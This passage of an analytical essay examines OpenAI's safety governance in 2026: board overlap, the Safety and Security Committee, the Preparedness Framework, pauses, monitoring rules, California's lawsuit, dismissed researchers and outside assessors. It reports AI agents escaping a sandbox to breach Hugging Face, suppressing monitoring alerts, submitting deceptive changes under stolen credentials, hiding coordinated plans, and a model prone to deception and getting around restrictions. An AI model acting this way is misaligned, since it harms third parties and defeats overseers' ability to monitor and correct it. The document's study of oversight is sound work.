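The attorneys general asked for slightly more separation. The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have at least one more director who served only on the Foundation's board. Delaware also required at least two such directors, including the SSC's chair, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

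In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but put them on both boards. Not For Private Gain pointed out that each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. Customers have reason to want a reliable product, but they may also want early access to the next one. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, and under the memorandum the company's board itself judges whether a director has a compromising interest.

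The second separate director was Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026. Critics behind the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* count two separate directors out of eleven and call this the bare minimum. They argue that the other nine have conflicting duties to the mission and to investors, and suspect that OpenAI timed the appointment to improve its image after a serious security incident in July.

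The overlap weakens the Foundation's most important power, which is to remove the company's directors if they neglect safety. Nine of the eleven people voting would be voting on themselves or on close colleagues. But directors who sit on both boards hear about the company's plans directly, whereas a fully separate Foundation board might know as little as the board of 2022 did. Under the memorandum, the chair stays off the company's board but can attend its meetings, which is meant to keep him both independent and informed.

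Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the final arrangement a "substantial improvement" over OpenAI's first proposal but still contrary to the charitable mission. By September 2026, shortly before Christiano's appointment, the coalition saw warning signs that the Foundation was not overseeing the company as closely as the attorneys general had intended.

### Christiano's appointment

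Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems in line with human interests, and advised the US government's centre for AI standards. He also attends OpenAI's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026).

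Christiano (2026) explained his decision on the day of the appointment in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He argues that AI systems may soon automate AI research and improve very quickly, and that current training rewards could lead such systems to seek power and conceal what they do. His subjective estimate of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control is 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes that OpenAI could reduce it significantly and that the SSC could use his expertise.

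Christiano said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He wants outsiders to judge developers by behavior and results they can verify. By that standard, his presence on the SSC is not itself evidence of good oversight.

Christiano's appointment does address the problem Weber described. He has worked on the methods OpenAI uses, so he can question a research lead without relying on a simplified account. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he makes it more likely that the overseer learns what a project is worth. But he is a part-time director and can examine only a small part of the company's work.

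### The five questions for the committee

1. **Who appoints and removes its members?** The memorandum names Kolter as the first chair but does not set out how members join or leave. The full Foundation board normally makes such decisions for its committees, and nine of its eleven members also direct the company. OpenAI must notify California in advance of any important change to the SSC's authority. The attorney general has no veto over such a change under the memorandum.

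2. **Who funds it?** The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources that it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This is a strong right, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time on supporting the SSC. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, as Lopatto and Field reported. They work for the company, and employees whom it lends to the SSC would normally depend on the company for their next post.

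3. **What can it see without permission?** The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives everything on AI safety and security that the company gives its directors. This right depends on how much management tells the directors. It would not have helped in 2022, when management did not tell the board about ChatGPT's launch. The Foundation can also ask for access to models and research, but it has to know what to ask for.

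4. **Can it stop work?** It can halt a release. Its power over training is less clear. The memorandum gives it oversight of "model development" and the authority to require safeguards, but mentions halting only in connection with releases. OpenAI has not published the contract that contains the approval right, so outsiders do not know which decisions need the SSC's consent.

5. **Who keeps the records on which it relies?** The memorandum does not provide for records independent of the company. The SSC therefore appears to depend on test results and incident reports from the company's own staff. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about earlier containment failures before OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

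## OpenAI's internal safety review during the incidents of 2026

In 2024 OpenAI said that the SSC would receive regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models and on post-release monitoring. In 2026 a series of incidents tested whether the employees who write and review such assessments could slow the company down.

### The Superalignment team's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but later press reports said the team never received it. Both leaders left in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups (Fortune, 2024).

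The team did research and could not block a release, so it was not strictly a control function. But safety reviewers also need computing power to test and monitor models, and they depend on the same managers for it. These managers can give chips to a safety team only by taking them from another project or buying more. If the safety team cannot order that transfer, it still has to negotiate for the chips after the chief executive has promised them.

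The promise was also hard to check. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power when it makes such a promise and 400 units a year later. A fifth of the original amount is 20 units, or 5% of the new total, but researchers who understood the promise as a fifth of whatever the company owned would expect 80. Settling the disagreement would require the total on the day of the promise, a record of what each team had used since, and a deadline. A safety team that cannot see those figures cannot prove that the company has broken its word, even if the team is short of chips.

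### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in October 2023 to assess whether its most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. That December, the company assigned existing products to Safety Systems, new frontier models to Preparedness, and future superintelligent models to Superalignment, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). The Preparedness team tested the models and wrote reports that others would use to make decisions. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, as Head of Preparedness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

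In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. According to a summary of the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

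The two accounts agree that separate people are responsible for separate risks. They disagree about whether those people still form a team, which matters if nobody else assesses a model as a whole. OpenAI warned in 2025 that a model with strong hacking skills might get past the sandboxes and monitoring that the company's other safeguards depend on. A biologist might therefore judge a model safe because the company monitors it, while a colleague in cybersecurity knows that the model can evade the monitoring. Both specialists report to Jain, who could connect the two findings.

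Specialists who work among researchers may also hear about problems earlier, though they may find it harder to oppose the people they work with every day. It is unclear what has happened to Scandinaro's post. In May 2026 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, listed the Head of Preparedness and the Head of Safety Systems separately. Either could propose changes to the framework. The spokesperson's denial, as Constantin quotes it, mentions only Jain.

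### Who assesses and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model that can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets is High. A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help is Critical. The review has six steps:

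1. Before deployment, staff run a set of automated tests on the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reads the report. It can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as tests by outside experts.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways in which the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that these work, and the risk that remains.
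4. The SAG judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
5. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation and makes the final decision.
6. The SSC oversees these decisions and can halt a release.

The SAG has some influence. It approves the descriptions of possible harm that OpenAI uses to set its thresholds, and it decides in doubtful cases whether the framework applies to a model. It can also seek independent opinions on the evidence. OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. A chief executive who overruled the SAG would therefore risk the staff finding out.

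The SAG consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. They answer to the leadership that can reject their advice, and some may come from departments that want the launch. The company supplies the money and computing power for a deep dive, and other employees compile the reports. Under the framework, the SAG should also keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

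In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the leadership has formal authority, but the SAG has real authority whenever the leaders have not studied the evidence themselves, which is probably common for routine releases. Leaders will take more interest in an important product, so the SAG is likely to have the least influence where a company most needs an independent check.

Another weakness is that most of the process is tied to deployment. The framework does cover important agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves over many steps) even if only OpenAI's employees use them, and it requires safeguards during the development of Critical models. For other models, OpenAI decides whether to review a version during training, based on its own forecasts of the risk.

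OpenAI described a broader process in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. It now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Reviewers can therefore object before employees start using a model, instead of waiting until launch.

The new account is less definite about who reviews decisions. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. The word "may" could reflect the looser style of a blog post, since the 2025 framework makes the SAG responsible for judging safeguards before a covered deployment. It could also mean that the staff who run a stage can decide whether to tell the SAG about it. A research lead could then avoid the SAG's scrutiny by treating a difficult decision as routine.

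### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 hundreds of agents running on unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit against OpenAI in November. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face reported the attack days later.

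OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do. If a company monitors only the models it believes to be dangerous, it will not monitor a dangerous model it believes to be safe, and so it loses a way to discover its mistake. OpenAI's framework already warned that any single test shows only the least a model can do, and that people may later find ways to get more out of it. This was a reason to monitor even models that had done poorly on tests.

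The SAG had no clear role at this point because the agents were in a pre-release test and the framework focused on deployments. Unless OpenAI had chosen the model for an early review, the SAG could have followed its rules without considering the test.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through a new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself on an incident it already understood, so the result is weak evidence that the system would catch a different kind of escape. But it suggests staff would have had more than a day to intervene if somebody had been watching.

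### The pauses in August

The breach led to several decisions to stop work. The table lists them together with the two that followed in September.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | Evidence | Who spoke for the decision | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the breach in July | Use of frontier models in research systems for work that could run code or reach the internet | The breach | The company | Delays to research; no figure given |
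| 7 August | Some work on the coming model Astra | Internal tests could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities | The company | No figure given |
| August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release | The breach and the tests of Astra | Altman and the company | "Significant" costs and delays; no figure given |
| August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | The breach and the tests of Astra | The company | A delay with no announced end date; no figure given |
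| Late September | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | A model reached the internet during training | The company | No figure given |
| 28 September | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on staying within instructions and reporting honestly | Jain | Loss of a planned product; no figure given |

OpenAI's reported statements did not identify which person or body made any of these decisions. The SAG may have recommended all six, or the leadership may have acted first and informed the group later. The difference matters because a company can show restraint without having an effective control function. If its leaders chose each pause themselves, the pauses are evidence about those leaders' priorities, which the next chief executive might not share.

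The decision on 7 August came closest to the written procedure. Staff tested Astra internally and compared the results with the threshold for Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold, and it paused some activities, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns*.

The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would be sufficient. OpenAI wrote at the time that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still planning the update when Astra may have reached it. The SAG therefore had no published standard for Critical safeguards by which to judge the new ones, and OpenAI's leaders had more freedom to decide what was enough.

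On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the breach and the preliminary evidence about Astra. The pause applied to the company's latest models intended for deployment, and gave staff time to strengthen the research systems, attack them in tests and extend the monitoring. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold while it studied smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Staff still had to move many other workloads to more secure systems.

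When Altman announced the pause on X, he wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt" that capabilities were outstripping safety, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). This standard lets OpenAI's leaders stop before a model crosses a formal threshold, but it also makes the pause depend on their own judgement, which the framework was meant to constrain.

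### The 30-minute rule

In the same announcement, OpenAI described a rule that lets staff stop work without waiting for the leadership. Help Net Security sets out the procedure:

1. Small programs called activation classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a word or part of a word. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators.
2. The investigators examine what the model did with its tools, whatever reasoning is visible, and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern first appearing.
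3. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams.
4. These teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

If both targets are met, the pause comes at most about an hour after the first sign of trouble. The rule covers all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Since 7 August it has also covered all use of Astra with tools.

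The rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, so uncertainty leads to a pause. Without it, a safety engineer who suspected a problem would have to persuade a research lead to interrupt an expensive run, and the run would probably continue if the evidence was unclear. Aghion and Tirole's overseer gets the same advantage when she refuses to approve a project until the staff have ruled out serious harm.

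The process is weakest where someone must judge whether an alert is false. Researchers know best what their model was supposed to be doing, so the safety and security teams may have to rely on the researchers' explanation. The published description does not specify what happens if the research team calls an alert harmless and the security team disagrees. An engineer who has 30 minutes to decide and must answer for an idle cluster of chips may also accept a plausible explanation too readily.

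OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. This is different from the fifth of its secured computing power that the company promised to the Superalignment team. Constantin describes the new requirement as a fifth of the machine, which overstates it, because the 20% applies only to the monitored work. The computing power for monitoring is more secure than the old promise in one respect, because monitoring is a condition of running the models and the safety staff do not have to claim their share from other teams afterwards.

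By November OpenAI could also stop work faster once someone gave the order. It said it could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and that the system stops work automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI's *Safety* news page presents Control Room, announced on 9 November, as a new way to track and stop AI workloads. With a 35-second stop, most of the delay comes from people deciding whether to use it, and an automatic stop removes that delay for one clear kind of breach.

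All of this depends on the alerts arriving. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, and California's attorney general cites this finding in the lawsuit. In the first section's example, researchers might keep misleading records of their own work, but here the model being monitored can interfere with the records, so even researchers who want to report honestly may have no evidence to report.

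### The escape in September

In September, a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged the escape within 15 minutes and an employee began to review the alert three minutes later. The team could investigate while the run was still under way. Two months earlier, OpenAI had not known that its agents had escaped until the victim of an attack told it.

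OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Some press reports linked this wider pause to the escape, and others to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI had already restructured its research systems after the Hugging Face breach, so a new escape was a reason to doubt the other runs that used those systems.

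Three days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an aspiration because nobody yet knows how to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft or nuclear plants.

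A requirement of this kind would close much of the gap in the 2025 framework, since reviewers could refuse consent during training rather than waiting for a release. Much would depend on who reads the document, because a research team can write a persuasive case for its own training run, and review by the team's own manager would add little. In November OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and that they slowed its releases.

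### The release that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users accurately what it had done. It had improved on an earlier weakness, giving up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off, since a model that persists through obstacles may also be more inclined to get around restrictions. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors.

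These faults do not correspond directly to the framework's thresholds, which cover whether a model could help with weapons, cyberattacks or AI research. OpenAI therefore seems to have applied a stricter or broader standard than its published thresholds required. That counts in favour of its internal review, because reviewers who can object only when a model crosses a fixed threshold will miss problems that nobody foresaw.

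OpenAI could probably bear the loss from withholding the product. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, so customers already had a new model, and it could hope to correct the faults in a later version. Withholding a product on which a year's revenue depended would have been a stronger test of the company's review.

Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but objects to a private company making it. He calls it "seemingly unilateral", meaning that no outside body appears to have had a say. The objection also applies inside the company, because it is unclear who made the decision. Jain explained it publicly, and a head of safety who can cancel a launch would be a powerful control function. But Jain's statement is also consistent with Altman making the decision and asking Jain to explain it.

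Shelving the release also did not restrict OpenAI's internal testing, where most of the 2026 incidents happened, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. The Hugging Face breach involved models that no customer had used. OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally. Jain said that the company wants development to be safe everywhere but sets an extremely high bar for models that it ships to users.

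### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under state laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. His office had begun a formal investigation of the breach and served a subpoena in September, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The claims in the complaint are allegations, which the state still has to prove. Four of them concern internal control:

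- OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies, and continued tests and experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.
- In the weeks before the breach, it ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's systems.
- It discovered its loss of control only because Hugging Face reported the attack.
- It admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

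OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press (AP) that the state was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions, and worked constructively with Bonta's office. In the reply the AP quoted, he did not address the claim that OpenAI had broken its own policies.

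Anthropic disclosed in July that its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. This supports Pusateri's point about the rest of the industry, and it means poor management at OpenAI cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI must still answer the charge about its internal policies, even if other companies have the same problem. If staff had rules for containing models and did not follow them, a better SAG would not have helped unless somebody was also checking what happened in the research systems every day.

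The allegation about discovery is the best supported, because it repeats OpenAI's own account and fits Pachocki's admission about monitoring. The claim that the company ignored earlier warnings is more serious and harder to prove. It could mean that an employee saw an alert and dismissed it, which would be a failure of authority or judgement, or that the evidence was in a log nobody had read, which would be a failure of record-keeping.

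The figure of more than 80 incidents is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a loss of control. A broad definition could include both a model that opens a public web page and the attack on Hugging Face. Closer monitoring could also have raised the total by detecting more incidents. If OpenAI could count the incidents, it had some record of them. For internal control, the exact number matters less than whether that record reached the SAG and the SSC while they were reviewing models.

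Bonta named both OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants. The SSC is part of the Foundation's board, so the suit targets the company's overseer as well as the company. He wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the conduct he alleges. OpenAI's legal department currently manages changes to the Frontier Governance Framework and presents important ones to the SSC, but neither could alter a court order.

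## Dismissed safety researchers and outside assessors at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the same week that it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Korbak had been the main technical contact for outsiders investigating the Hugging Face breach, so the dismissals raised doubts about how freely OpenAI's staff could talk to the outside assessors the company had promised to admit.

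### The three researchers and their letter

On 8 October the researchers published a letter to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council, which they described as responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, begins with their work at the company.

Korbak studied whether people can detect a model's intentions by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. He had helped investigate why this had become harder with Astra-class models. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute and then helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. Balesni tested models for signs that they were pursuing aims of their own. Before joining OpenAI, he had been a founding member of Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation that OpenAI later chose as an outside assessor.

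The researchers' accounts of their dismissals differ. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the organisation it had invited to investigate the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He replied that talking to METR was his job. In the letter, the researchers add that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was still developing its policies during it, and that Korbak had tried to follow the existing rules.

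Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and top executives and understood that senior people supported it. He also checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Wang's case concerned an executive's email account, which she had permission to use for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it didn't, and the executive's messages kept appearing in her inbox. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the account.

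All three denied leaking to The Information for an article about new model designs that might be harder to monitor. They also mentioned rumours about a shared board-level memo and said OpenAI had never raised that allegation with them.

OpenAI replied on X the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. ABC News noted that OpenAI gave no further specifics.

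### What neither side has shown

The two accounts conflict most directly over the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers describe policies the company was still working out. A dated copy of the rules for Korbak's contacts with METR would largely settle the question, but OpenAI's brief statement did not include one. The statement also did not explain what information the three had mishandled, who had received it or what harm this had caused.

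The researchers have not proved their case either. Their letter reproduces neither Wang's requests to the IT department nor any messages in which managers approved the researchers' contacts. Those documents would not be enough to prove Balesni's claim about OpenAI's motive. He would also need evidence that OpenAI had tolerated similar conduct from people whose work was less inconvenient. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can dismiss someone for a real breach that it would have overlooked in another employee.

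OpenAI gave the same explanation for dismissing three people who had done very different things. If Wang's account is accurate, she made a small mistake and reported it at once, as most companies would want. Korbak and Balesni had to decide how much to tell outsiders whose help OpenAI had sought or whose cooperation it needed. An employee who hears only that all three broke the rules on sensitive information cannot tell which of these acts would get her fired. She may avoid all of them, even if OpenAI had good grounds for each dismissal.

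OpenAI staff can report problems through an anonymous Integrity Line, which the company introduced in April 2024. OpenAI's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and the company may pass some issues to the board's audit committee. OpenAI distinguishes raising a concern from revealing trade secrets, and its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists using non-approved communication channels as an example of misconduct.

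These rules suit an employee who wants to report wrongdoing they have seen. They are much less helpful to an employee whose job is to give information to outsiders, and who must judge every day what those outsiders need and what is secret. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations. Clear guidance would also protect the company's secrets, since staff who know the limits are less likely to cross them by mistake.

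The dismissals also show a limit to the SSC's powers. OpenAI's commitments to California allow the committee to halt a release, but they do not clearly give it a role in decisions to dismiss the people who prepare its evidence. The SSC could therefore keep its formal authority but lose the employees most willing to give it bad news.

### The personal risk of raising concerns

Researchers had found similar fears elsewhere in the technology industry before these dismissals. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin, Smart and colleagues (2023) interviewed about 25 technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into the development of AI products. These workers struggled to get attention when their companies put product launches first, and found it hard to express ethical problems in the metrics managers used to judge success. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they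 relied on. Many had to depend on personal persuasion instead of a fixed procedure, so they bore the risk of raising a problem as individuals, and the study found that this risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds.

*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen, Dabbish and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 115 people who worked in software, not only on AI teams, and interviewed 21, on five continents. Participants often recognised an ethical problem but could do little about it because of their employers' incentives or their own insecure circumstances. The paper concluded that training engineers to spot problems would not be enough unless they also had more power to resolve them.

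Neither study can show how often companies punish people who object. The participants described their own experience, and people with bad experiences may be more willing to talk. Few of them are likely to have been as secure as OpenAI's three researchers, who were well known in a field short of specialists and could probably find other work. In this respect the three researchers resemble Weber's officials with private means, who could risk losing their posts. A junior employee whose visa depends on her job would have more to lose.

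The studies suggest why a hotline is not enough. It protects an employee when she makes a report, but afterwards she still depends on her managers for promotion, interesting work and a place in the next reorganisation. Outside assessors are meant to reduce this dependence, since OpenAI cannot dismiss another organisation's staff, though it can still decide when they come in and what they see.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach

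OpenAI first gave outsiders a large role after the breach, when it invited three researchers to examine what its agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, both METR employees, and Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy.

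InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the three researchers had only six days on site. OpenAI first allowed two days, then invited them back twice. If all three were there every day, they spent a total of 18 person-days on site.

OpenAI also restricted the researchers to the single week of the attack, although the agents had been breaking into systems for two months, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI's 38-page report covered the whole period in less depth than METR's 91 pages, so the public has only the company's account of most of those two months. The researchers could not query the model that was mainly responsible, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the breach. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use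 it either.

The three were examining the activity of around 1,200 agents, far more than they could follow by reading the transcripts themselves. They gave much of the work to AI agents and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had participated in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the report as calling a manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time available.

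The results needed a lot of checking. Greenblatt wrote that the analysis agents often left out key details, made mistakes or were overconfident, Mother Jones reported in November. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, since other agents had approved the plan.

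The three researchers did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they were not confident they would have detected it. This weakens any finding that something did not happen. A person can check a reported break-in by reading the transcript in which it appears, but confirming that the analysis agents missed no others would require rereading all the transcripts. Using a different company's model, or giving people more time to read samples, would have given the investigators some protection.

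OpenAI still allowed more scrutiny than it had to. The investigation revealed how the agents had coordinated their plans and tried to keep them secret, and The Indian Express described the report as the most comprehensive account of the breach so far. Korbak was the investigators' technical contact throughout, and OpenAI dismissed him about five weeks after they published their findings.

### A test of the monitoring system

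METR and Redwood took part in a second exercise that summer, under different conditions from the first. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organisation looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Both researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

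They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Without access to the code, they would probably have missed at least some of these. OpenAI later told the two organisations that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified this.

The public also learned much less than OpenAI, which received a full 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. There are good reasons not to publish instructions for evading a monitoring system, but readers who do not know that the company has cut something may mistake a partial account for a complete one.

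### Altman's pledge and METR's proposal

On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had promised to admit outside evaluators, Altman said OpenAI would give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He did not define employee-like access, and employees have different levels of access. For example, a researcher may be able to read training code that a lawyer in the same company cannot.

Ten days later OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. The principles include giving the company time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers often accept such a delay because criminals could exploit an unrepaired flaw. A delay is harder to justify when the finding is that managers ignored a warning, since that gives attackers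 nothing to exploit.

METR's October proposal was more precise than Altman's pledge. In it, METR described a broad survey of misalignment, the ways a developer's models might act against the developer's intentions, and tried to establish the worst outcomes the developer's agents could plausibly cause. Mother Jones quotes METR as saying that investigators should ideally have access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", which would include the training code and the company's simulation tools. Under this standard, an assessor studying training would need what OpenAI's own training researchers use, but not, for example, its customer contracts.

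According to thezvi, METR also wanted to analyse incidents inside the company, citing the Hugging Face breach as an example. Incidents are useful evidence because they show what models did outside designed tests and how staff responded. An assessor could find out whether an engineer saw an alert, whom she told, and whether a manager let the run continue.

### The assessments announced in November

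On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, will examine different parts of OpenAI's safety work. Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the programme also supports its commitment to independent assessments under a voluntary agreement with the White House.

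| Assessor | What it will examine | What it will have to work with | Main reported limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, records of flagged behavior, approved researchers | OpenAI must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
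| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One training run; narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Selected models and tests, transcripts, safety case documents | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
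| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Internal models and systems, together with Goodfire's own analysis platform | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

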